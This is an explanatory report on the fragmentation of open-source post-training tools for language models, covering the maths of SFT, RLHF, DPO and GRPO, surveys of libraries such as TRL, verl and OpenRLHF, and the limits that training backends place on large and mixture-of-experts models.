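# Fragmentation of open-source post-training tools for language models: engineering cost, reproducibility and fair comparison

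## What does post-training software have to do?

Post-training is all the training that a language model receives after pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and a model with no further training continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

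Open-source post-training software consists of dozens of libraries, most of them built around one training engine or one family of methods. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) argue that this division adds engineering work and makes alignment methods hard to reproduce or compare fairly. They make this argument to motivate their own toolkit, AlignTune, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. The two effects also need different evidence, because extra work takes time but can still end in a correct result. An unfair comparison may take no extra time and still leave the field believing that one method beats another when the real difference lay in the code.

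### The methods and their formulas

The same notation works for all the methods. A prompt is $x$, and a response is $y$, with a length of $|y|$ tokens. The $t$-th token of the response is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its weights. The probability it assigns to the next token is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

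**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The SFT loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the example. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert points out, but SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model does not learn to write users' questions. The programmer must also choose which replies to count in a conversation of several turns. Some code counts only the assistant's last reply, and some counts all of its replies.

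**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** begins where SFT ends. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, set the pattern. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. For one pair of responses the reward model's loss is

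$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ its weights, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The policy then learns to write responses with high scores, under a restraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

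The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy drifts towards text that the reward model scores unreliably.

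The usual algorithm for this problem is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the token has become since then. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was after that token than expected. The expectation comes from a value network, a second trained model that predicts the remaining reward at each token. The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage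 once that token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. The KL penalty does not appear in this formula because it is standard to subtract it from each token's reward before computing the advantages.

**Preference optimisation** trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without sampling new ones. Its standard method, DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who started from the same goal as RLHF and noticed that it has an exact solution:

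$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best possible policy for a reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the reward model's loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. If $h_\theta(y)$ stands for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which shows how much likelier the response $y$ has become under training, the loss is

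$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over a fixed dataset of pairs. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly on the pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order.

**GRPO**, short for group relative policy optimisation, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the value network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group's average takes over the job of the value network's prediction:

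$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ gets this same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

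with $J_i$ the contribution of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the same ratio as in PPO, for token $t$ of that response. The KL penalty now sits in the objective and no longer in the reward. Other versions of the formula exist; the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for one, uses a single ratio for the whole response and no average over tokens.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

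### Which parts each method needs

| Part | SFT | RLHF with PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reference model | no | yes | yes | only with a KL penalty |
| Source of reward | none | reward model | none; uses preference pairs | reward model or reward function |
| Value network | no | yes | no | no |
| Sampler | no | yes | no | yes |

PPO is the most demanding method. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the library verl, describes a typical PPO system as four language models in memory at once: the policy (which it calls the actor), the value network (the critic), the reference model and the reward model. The reference and reward models only run forwards, so the GPUs need to hold only their weights. The policy and value network are trained, so the GPUs must also hold their gradients and the optimiser's running statistics.

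DPO removes the reward model, the value network and the sampler, leaving something much like SFT with a second, frozen model. GRPO brings the sampler back and relies on it more than PPO did, because it needs several responses per prompt. It often doesn't need a learned reward model, since in mathematics or programming a short function can check the answer or run the tests. According to Lambert, many GRPO-style runs on reasoning tasks also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the need for the reference model. TRL is one of the most widely used post-training libraries, and its release post, Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), argues that a library designed around the original form of the reward model would have gone out of date twice. Reward models looked essential under PPO, became optional under DPO and returned in GRPO-style training as plain checking functions.

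A finished model has usually been trained with several methods in sequence. Lambert summarises the Tülu 3 recipe as SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Some 2026 recipes add a stage in which several specialist models teach a single student on the student's own responses; Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Anyone following such a recipe with a library that covers only one family of methods has to move the model, its data format and its settings from one codebase to another.

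### One GRPO step, from prompts to new weights

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries, works through a typical batch of 64 prompts with eight responses to each. The trainer draws the prompts from the dataset and passes them to the inference engine, the software that generates text quickly. The engine writes the 512 responses, or rollouts, one token at a time, which takes most of the step's time. On one H100 GPU, generation takes about three minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters and responses of 2,000 tokens, and about 3.7 hours for a model with 32 billion parameters and responses of 32,000 tokens. A single slow response delays its whole group, because the group's average depends on all eight responses to the prompt.

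Reward code then scores each response, and the trainer turns the scores into advantages. To update the policy, the training engine runs all 512 responses through it again, this time keeping the values needed to compute gradients. It then evaluates the objective and changes the weights.

The inference engine still holds the old weights at this point, so the last step is to copy the new ones to it. For a policy of 70 billion parameters, this means moving 140 gigabytes in every iteration. Sheng and colleagues cite transfer times of up to 36.4% of the iteration when training and generation run on separate devices. In the simplest arrangement, each stage waits for the one before, so the next batch begins only after the copy. All 16 libraries in the survey aim to let generation and training overlap, though some do so only partly. When they overlap, the policy trains on responses generated by a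 slightly older version of itself.

Training and generation use separate engines, although one would be simpler, because they strain the hardware differently. Training is limited by arithmetic and generation by memory traffic. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Training may work best with the model split across all eight, while generation can run faster with four copies running side by side, each split across two GPUs. The copying step therefore has to rearrange the weights as well as move them.

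### The layers of software

A library that runs this loop stands on several other pieces of software, most of them from different teams.

The *model definition* is the code that lays out the network and loads its weights, often from Hugging Face's Transformers library. The *training engine* computes gradients and splits the work across GPUs. It can give each GPU a different share of the data (data parallelism), split individual matrices across GPUs (tensor parallelism), or place successive layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). DeepSpeed and FSDP build on data parallelism by spreading the weights, gradients and optimiser state across the GPUs to save memory. Megatron can combine all of these splits. The *inference engine*, commonly vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts.

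*Orchestration* software starts these programs on the right machines, carries data between them and, in some systems, restarts them after a crash. Eight of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey use the framework Ray for this, and several others use Python threads and queues. *Reward code* contains the checking functions or calls the reward model. *Evaluation* code tests the trained model on benchmarks, often through a separate package such as lm-eval.

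The post-training library sits on top of these components and provides the loss functions, data preparation and default settings. It also contains a good deal of glue code, written only to connect tools that were not designed to work together. For example, some of the token probabilities in the ratio $\rho_t$ come from the inference engine and others from the training engine. Lambert counts storing and recomputing them as a substantial part of the scaffolding in distributed systems.

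A published result depends on all of these layers. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. One team produced both scores with the same tools, so the gain is reasonable evidence for the training stage as that team ran it. If another group reported 50% for a rival method, using a different loss implementation, inference engine and answer checker, the 1.7-point gap could come from any of these differences.

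Two further techniques and one type of model place particular demands on these layers. One of the techniques, LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. This cuts the number of trainable parameters by more than 99%. For a model of about 7 billion parameters, Hugging Face gives the size of the added matrices as about 50 megabytes, small enough to copy to the inference engine in under a millisecond.

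A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. Hugging Face says open models of this type are becoming the default starting point for post-training.

Expert parallelism places different experts on different processors. Without it, libraries that split a model with DeepSpeed's ZeRO method must gather every expert's weights for each forward pass, which cancels the intended efficiency gain of the mixture-of-experts design.

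### What "backend" means

Writers on post-training use "backend" for software of very different scope. Lambert uses it for an engine, such as vLLM for inference or FSDP for training. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use it for a whole implementation of the training stack, and their two backends are the libraries TRL and Unsloth. Hugging Face's survey mixes the two uses in one table, where the training backend column lists DeepSpeed, FSDP2 and Megatron for most libraries, but Unsloth for one and TRL for another.

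The difference affects what it means to complain that a library is tied to one backend. If the backend is a training engine, the complaint is about which models fit on which hardware, and replacing the engine should in principle leave the method's formula unchanged. If the backend is a whole library, replacing it may also change the loss function, data formatting and other defaults, any of which can change the trained model. Backends in this larger sense are also not always separate software. Unsloth builds directly on TRL's trainers, according to the Hugging Face release post, so comparing the two partly means comparing TRL with a modified TRL.

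## Which libraries exist, and why are there so many?

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the field. *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) compares ten reinforcement learning libraries. Hugging Face compares nine post-training libraries in the TRL release post and sixteen reinforcement learning libraries in *Keep the Tokens Flowing*. The three lists overlap and together name 22 libraries. The release post also mentions Axolotl and Unsloth without comparing them, which brings the total to 24. One of the 24, Tinker, is a managed cloud service rather than software that users run on their own machines. Some libraries appear in none of the surveys, such as ms-swift, a fine-tuning library from Alibaba's ModelScope community.

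Most of the 24 libraries are for either general fine-tuning or large-scale reinforcement learning. A general fine-tuning library lets one person adapt a model on a single GPU, often with one short script. A reinforcement learning system has to coordinate generation, scoring and training across many GPUs. Hugging Face rates verl's setup burden as very high, because users must run both Ray and a separate rollout engine. Almost no libraries are dedicated to preference optimisation, so people who want DPO usually find it in a more general library. The closest to a dedicated library is OAT, from the research group SAIL-SG, which offers DPO and three related methods but also PPO and GRPO.

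| Library | Maker | Methods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General fine-tuning** | | | |
| TRL | Hugging Face | SFT, preference optimisation, RL, distillation | version 1.19.0 in December 2026 |
| Axolotl | Axolotl AI | several, on TRL's trainers | current in March 2026 |
| Unsloth | Unsloth AI | several, on TRL's trainers | current in March 2026 |
| LLaMA-Factory | Yaowei Zheng and colleagues | SFT; DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO through TRL | current in March 2026 |
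| torchtune | PyTorch team at Meta | SFT, DPO, PPO, distillation | development stopped in 2025 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | |
| OpenRLHF | OpenRLHF team | SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO | new method in September 2026 |
| verl | ByteDance | SFT, PPO, GRPO and variants | version 0.9.1 in November 2026 |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | SFT, DPO, GRPO | current in March 2026 |
| slime | Tsinghua University and Z.ai | PPO, GRPO | current in March 2026 |
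| AReaL | Ant Group | PPO, GRPO | current in March 2026 |
| ROLL | Alibaba | PPO, GRPO and others | current in March 2026 |
| SkyRL | UC Berkeley | PPO, GRPO | current in March 2026 |
| PRIME-RL | Prime Intellect | SFT, distillation, GRPO-style RL | current in March 2026 |
| open-instruct | Allen Institute for AI | SFT, DPO, RL | current in March 2026 |
| TorchForge | PyTorch team at Meta | GRPO | paused; work moved to torchtitan |
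| NeMo-Aligner | NVIDIA | RLHF and others | archived in November 2025 |

Sources disagree even on the methods column. Griggs and Moritz list DPO among verl's methods, while Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison marks verl as having no preference training.

### Who builds on whom

Many of these libraries share code. TRL's trainers are light wrappers around the general trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Axolotl and Unsloth both build on TRL's trainers, so when TRL's developers rename an argument or change a default, the change reaches users of all three. TRL can in turn call Unsloth's optimised GPU routines. ART, a reinforcement learning library from CoreWeave, uses the whole Unsloth library as its default training backend.

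LLaMA-Factory borrows more selectively, taking DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO from TRL. KTO learns preferences from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Hugging Face's comparison of nine libraries lists KTO and ORPO under both TRL and LLaMA-Factory, but both libraries use TRL's implementation.

verl has the largest family in reinforcement learning. RAGEN extends it with a clearer interface for environments, the programs that a model acts in and gets feedback from over several turns. The project page for verl lists more than 70 projects built with the library. Many are the experiments behind a single paper or model, but some, such as Easy-R1 and verl-agent, are frameworks for other people to use. In 2026 the family gained VeRL-Omni for models that handle images and sound, verl-vla for robot control, and VeRL-Tinker, which runs training loops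 in Tinker's style on GPUs that the user controls.

OpenRLHF also has forks, which are copies of the code that are developed separately. Its developers list LMM-R1, for models that take images as well as text, and MARTI, for systems of several interacting agents. Bugs in the original remain in a fork until someone copies the fixes over.

At most 20 of the 24 libraries are independent implementations. Axolotl, Unsloth and RAGEN are each built on another library, and Griggs and Moritz describe Verifiers as built on TRL. LLaMA-Factory, ART and the Nous Research library Atropos each rely on TRL or Unsloth for part of their training. The true number is probably lower than 20, since Griggs and Moritz found that several reinforcement learning libraries derive their training code from TRL and that many others use verl's.

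Shared code affects reproducibility. A researcher who gets the same DPO result in TRL and LLaMA-Factory has mostly run the same code twice, so a mistake in TRL's loss could appear in both results. Libraries that share code can also behave differently, because the library built on top can set its own defaults.

### How much people use each library

The most common measure of use is downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to Hugging Face's figures for March 2026, TRL had 3.0 million downloads a month, torchtune 370,900, Tinker 363,300, verl 101,600, LLaMA-Factory 25,600, OpenRLHF 3,600 and OAT 218. TRL accounts for about 78% of the total for these seven. There is no figure for PRIME-RL or for ServiceNow's library, PipelineRL.

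Ranking the libraries by GitHub stars, which work roughly like public bookmarks, gives a different order. LLaMA-Factory leads with 69,000, followed by verl with 20,200, TRL with 17,800 and OpenRLHF with 9,200. OpenRLHF has about half as many stars as TRL but roughly one eight-hundredth of its downloads. Stars are also a poor measure of use, since people rarely remove them, but the download gap seems too large to reflect only the number of people training models.

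Some of TRL's downloads don't come from people choosing TRL. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to trl* warns that counts may include automated test systems, which can reinstall a package every time a programmer changes some code. Mirrors, which are servers that keep their own copy of the whole index, also add to the total. According to PyPI Stats, they fetch each new version as it appears, so downloads jump on release days. These are frequent for TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL* had reached version 1.19.0 by early December 2026, or about one new minor version every two weeks since 1.0. Axolotl and Unsloth also depend on TRL, so people who install either one normally download TRL as well.

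PyPI's download count misses other kinds of use. verl's collection of training recipes records the exact version of the code that each recipe needs, and users can install that version directly from GitHub instead of PyPI. A company can download a package once, put it in a container image (a packaged copy of a whole software environment) and run that image on hundreds of machines. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments of TRL are private and that TRL's full reach is hard to measure. A download also counts the same whether it comes from a student fine-tuning a model with half a billion parameters or a team using verl on one with 671 billion.

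Download counts can overstate a library's current popularity, because old scripts and test systems can keep installing it long after people have stopped choosing it for new work. The strongest reason for caution is torchtune, which had 370,900 monthly downloads eleven months after its last release, when its developers had already stopped adding features.

TRL's lead is too large for most of these problems to erase. Ecosyste.ms' *trl*, an undated entry in an index of open-source packages, lists a similar 2.43 million downloads a month and 47 other packages that depend on the library. The ranking of the other libraries is much less certain. For reinforcement learning research, verl's list of more than 70 projects is probably better evidence of its influence than its download count. The most useful figure for judging comparisons between methods would be the share of published results that came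 from each library, which downloads and stars can't show.

### Why new libraries kept appearing

Of the ten libraries Griggs and Moritz compared, seven were first released between January and June 2025: RAGEN, AReaL, Verifiers, NeMo-RL, ROLL, SkyRL and slime. They date TRL to January 2023 (though its first code is from about 2020), OpenRLHF to July 2023 and verl to November 2024. They link the growth to the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, an openly available model trained with GRPO. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since the seven libraries appeared in the months after R1's release. However, the sample somewhat exaggerates the cluster, because they chose libraries partly for recent activity, which excluded older projects that had become inactive.

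A new method makes a new library attractive because it changes the parts a library has to manage. OpenRLHF was developed around PPO, and its developers used Ray to place PPO's four models on different GPUs. DPO needs little of this infrastructure, and GRPO needs only part of it. Many teams started new libraries, but TRL's developers kept adding to theirs, which had more than 75 methods by March 2026.

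Torchtune's developers started the library in late 2023 to make fine-tuning accessible when renting GPUs was too expensive for many people. When they announced the end of its development, they cited growing scale, the new emphasis on agents and a "reinforcement learning renaissance", and chose to meet those demands in a new repository.

Sometimes a new library appears because an older one lacks a feature, and remains after the older one adds it. In 2025 TRL had no built-in way to train a model that acts in an arbitrary environment over several turns, and Griggs and Moritz report that this gap led to libraries like Verifiers. TRL supported environments by March 2026, but Verifiers was still available, with 3,876 stars and a place in Hugging Face's survey.

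Long rollouts created a harder problem, because GRPO has to wait for the slowest response to each prompt, and a reasoning model's responses to one prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Hugging Face calculates that generating 32,000-token responses with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 28 minutes per step, even on eight GPUs. If generation and training alternate, the training GPUs sit idle during that time. Agents make the delays less predictable, because one tool call may return in seconds while a long chain of calls may run for hours.

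To overlap generation and training, a library needs separate GPUs for each, a buffer for finished rollouts, and a way to limit or correct for the age of the weights used to generate them. It also needs a rule for responses that are unfinished when new weights arrive, and libraries differ in the rule they use. PipelineRL swaps the weights between two tokens and lets the response continue. In its fully asynchronous mode, verl saves the unfinished response and resumes it after the update. SkyRL cancels the request and resubmits it with the text generated so far, while OAT waits for the batch to finish.

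Rules like these affect most of the training loop, so they are awkward to add to a library built to finish each stage before starting the next. TRL's standard GRPO trainer worked that way in March 2026, when TRL's developers had only an early design for an asynchronous trainer. By December, the asynchronous trainer was in the stable part of TRL, and more than a dozen other libraries already had one.

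Many of the makers are also companies with their own hardware and models to support. Google's Tunix uses the JAX framework and mainly targets TPUs, the chips that Google designs. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL can train with the company's own engine, Megatron. The slime team supports only Megatron and SGLang because they are fast on large mixture-of-experts models. PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and AReaL use ordinary Python tools instead of Ray. Hugging Face suggests a related reason for this choice, which is that a team that controls the whole system and always uses the same arrangement of machines may prefer simple tools that are easy to debug.

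This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on design choices rather than on companies' statements about why they built a library at all. Companies with their own library also take part in shared ones. verl's developers name Alibaba's Qwen team and NVIDIA's researchers among its adopters and contributors, alongside Microsoft Research and Amazon.

Lack of information about the alternatives cannot fully explain the number of libraries either. Griggs and Moritz made their comparison while developing their own reinforcement learning library. Hugging Face surveyed sixteen libraries to plan another asynchronous trainer, although it added that trainer to TRL instead of starting a new project.

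### What happened to the earlier libraries

Some early libraries fell out of use. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, and trlX, from the research group CarperAI, both date from 2022, when most reinforcement learning for language models used PPO. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat followed in 2023 and packaged the whole InstructGPT training sequence. None of the three appears in the surveys by Griggs and Moritz or Hugging Face. Their absence shows that people comparing libraries in 2025 and 2026 no longer treated them as serious options, though a notice from the maintainers would be stronger evidence of abandonment. The Allen Institute had moved its own work to open-instruct.

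Earlier libraries continued to influence later ones. In 2024, OpenRLHF's developers still used DeepSpeed-Chat as the baseline, and advertised that OpenRLHF was more than twice as fast as an optimised version of it. verl's developers say that DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner inspired its design.

NeMo-Aligner is a clearer case because NVIDIA deliberately replaced it. NVIDIA had used it to train the Instruct and Reward versions of Nemotron-4-340B. Its replacement, NeMo-RL, came out in March 2025. On 15 May, NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner and recommended that users switch, and on 19 November the repository became read-only. An Ecosyste.ms index entry made after maintenance ended shows 122 open issues. Anyone who wants to repeat the Nemotron training with the original software now has to use an archived library that will receive no more fixes.

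Meta's PyTorch team ended active development of its library torchtune when the project had more than 150 contributors and 21 training recipes. The maintainer ebsmothers announced the decision, effective immediately, in *The future of torchtune*. The team promised critical fixes during 2025 and a new product in a new repository. The last version listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchtune* is 0.6.1, but Hugging Face found a commit to the project from March 2026.

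The same team then released TorchForge, a reinforcement learning library that combined vLLM with two Meta projects: torchtitan, a platform for training large models, and Monarch, a framework for coordinating many machines. PyTorch's *introducing torchforge* called the library experimental and promised to support early users as its interfaces changed. According to SourcePulse's *torchforge by meta-pytorch*, a third-party listing, the developers have since paused it and consolidated the work into torchtitan.

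*torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (May 2026), the PyTorch team's development log, supports that account. It describes a GRPO program in torchtitan's experiments folder. The developers had cut its generation time from 262 seconds to 5.4 and its training time from 157 seconds to 17.1. The engineering had clearly continued, but a user who followed the team from torchtune to TorchForge to torchtitan would have had to move their code twice.

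Age alone does not explain which projects end. OpenRLHF is older than most of the libraries in the surveys, and its developers were still adding methods in September 2026. When DeepSpeed limited the size of model they could train, they added a second training backend, Molt, which they say can scale to hundreds of billions of parameters without changing users' workflow. verl has also continued. ByteDance Seed's *verl 0.8.0* (2026) came out on 1 June, and version 0.9.1 was available by mid-November.

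## What can a user not do in a library tied to one backend?

A library's users can rarely add a second training backend themselves, as OpenRLHF's developers did, because code written for one engine is spread throughout the library. The library relies on its training engine to split the weights across GPUs, save checkpoints and gather the weights for the inference engine, and DeepSpeed, FSDP and Megatron each do these jobs differently. A feature such as LoRA affects all three jobs, so developers must write and test it separately for each engine. Until they do, the feature is unavailable on the remaining engines, even though the method's formula does not rule it out.

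Most of the evidence on these limits comes from a survey of sixteen reinforcement learning libraries that Hugging Face published in March 2026. It compares them on seven points: how they coordinate their programs, store finished rollouts, copy new weights to the inference engine, deal with rollouts from old weights, treat unfinished rollouts, support LoRA, and split training across GPUs. The last two matter most here. The survey covers only libraries designed to overlap generation with training, so it leaves out TRL and LLaMA-Factory. OpenRLHF is also missing, and one author told a reader who asked why that the list was a first pass. The survey did not include tests of the libraries against each other, so it shows which features exist but not how well they work. Several entries are now out of date.

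Half of the sixteen libraries already had more than one training backend in March. AReaL and ROLL had three each, and verl, NeMo-RL, SkyRL and MILES could all use either FSDP or Megatron. One of Atropos's two backends is TRL, itself a whole library. The other eight libraries had one backend each, such as Megatron for slime and DeepSpeed for OAT. Open-instruct was also listed with only DeepSpeed, but according to Ai2's *OLMo-core Sharding and Parallelism*, its DPO and GRPO trainers now run on OLMo-core, which uses FSDP2. The choice of inference backend was narrower, with seven libraries working only with vLLM and two only with SGLang.

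The set of engines a library supports can also shrink. In September 2025, Griggs and Moritz listed DeepSpeed as a training engine for both SkyRL and AReaL. Six months later, Hugging Face's table didn't list it for either library, though both had gained other engines.

### Large models and mixture-of-experts models

DeepSpeed's ZeRO method has three stages. Stage 1 spreads the optimiser state across the GPUs, stage 2 also spreads the gradients, and stage 3 also spreads the weights. FSDP in its usual form works much like stage 3. Each GPU stores a slice of every layer, collects the other slices of a layer just before computing it, and discards them afterwards. During the computation, it must hold the whole layer, along with the intermediate values for its share of the data. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's calculation across GPUs, so no GPU needs the whole layer.

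This is why Hugging Face calls the training engine the most consequential choice for teams going beyond 30 billion parameters. In March, TRL, LLaMA-Factory and PipelineRL had no tensor parallelism of their own for training. Support can also differ between training stages within one library. Ai2 suggests that open-instruct users turn on tensor parallelism when they run DPO on models of 32 billion parameters or more, but the library's GRPO trainer doesn't have it, so a model that fits on a team's GPUs during DPO may not fit during GRPO.

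Megatron supports tensor parallelism, but slime and MILES, which use it, have to convert a Hugging Face checkpoint before they can load it. Libraries that use FSDP or DeepSpeed can usually load the checkpoint directly. Google's Tunix needs a separate version of the model written for JAX. Users of a newly released architecture may have to wait for someone to write the conversion code or the JAX version.

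The choice of engine matters much more for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Under ZeRO stage 3 without expert parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of every expert, so it must collect all the experts in a layer before computing it. In 16-bit precision, each GPU receives about 60 gigabytes of weights over one forward pass, as much as for an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model. Collecting only the experts in use would save little, because the thousands of tokens on a GPU together use nearly every expert. With expert parallelism, each expert stays on its own GPU, and the tokens travel to it and back.

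Hugging Face concludes that libraries based on ZeRO lose the advantage of these models entirely. That is slightly too strong, since each token still passes through only a few experts and the saving in arithmetic remains. The loss is in communication, and it can be large. The developers of ms-swift timed both engines in their own library and reported the results in ms-swift's *Quick Start*:

| Model | GPUs | Megatron | ZeRO stage 2 | ZeRO stage 3 |
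|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, without experts | 8 | 9.04 s per step | 10.32 s | 10.56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with experts | 16 | 9.6 s per step | out of memory | 91.2 s |

Stage 3 was 17% slower than Megatron on the ordinary model and 9.5 times slower on the mixture-of-experts model. Stage 2 ran out of memory because it keeps all the weights on every GPU, and 60 gigabytes of weights leave little room on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Collecting the experts probably explains only part of the 9.5-fold gap. The second test ran on two machines, where communication is slower than within one. It also used a Transformers version older than 5.0, and the developers note that newer versions have a faster way to compute the experts. Their figures show what a user of that software would have experienced, but overstate the gain from expert parallelism alone.

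In March, Hugging Face said that six libraries handled expert parallelism correctly: verl, slime, MILES, ROLL and NeMo-RL through Megatron, and PRIME-RL through FSDP2. Its table also lists expert parallelism for AReaL, ART and SkyRL, which would bring the total to nine of the sixteen libraries. PipelineRL, OAT, open-instruct and the trainer that comes with Verifiers relied on ZeRO and had no expert parallelism. TRL's developers named it as future work.

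DeepSpeed has since added AutoEP, which searches a Hugging Face model for its mixture-of-experts layers when training starts and replaces them with versions that use expert parallelism, so users only have to edit a configuration file. The first version, in DeepSpeed's *Add AutoEP*, worked with ZeRO stages 0 to 2. Stage 3 was harder because it splits every weight across all the GPUs, while expert parallelism assigns whole experts to particular GPUs. nathon-lee (2026) proposed a way to combine them in *Enable AutoEP Compatibility with ZeRO-3*, eighteen days after the survey came out, and DeepSpeed's *AutoEP (Automatic Expert Parallelism)* now lists stage 3 as supported with restrictions.

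AutoEP has presets for six model families, including Mixtral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and they require Transformers 5.0 or later. At stage 3, it doesn't work with sequence parallelism, which splits one long text across several GPUs. PipelineRL and open-instruct both combined stage 3 with sequence parallelism in March, so their users would have to choose between long rollouts and AutoEP's efficient handling of experts. Before users can benefit from AutoEP, a library's developers also have to change the weight-copying step, because the trainer must now fetch each expert from the GPU that holds it and then send it to the inference engine.

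Some features, such as routing replay, need changes in both the inference engine and the training engine. In routing replay, the inference engine records which experts each token used, and the training engine then uses the same ones. Hugging Face found no library in its survey that could do this. By April, slides from the PyTorch Conference (2026) showed vLLM recording the experts for every token and layer, and NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation* now includes a guide to the technique.

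### Adapters

LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. Training normally starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million numbers in $W$.

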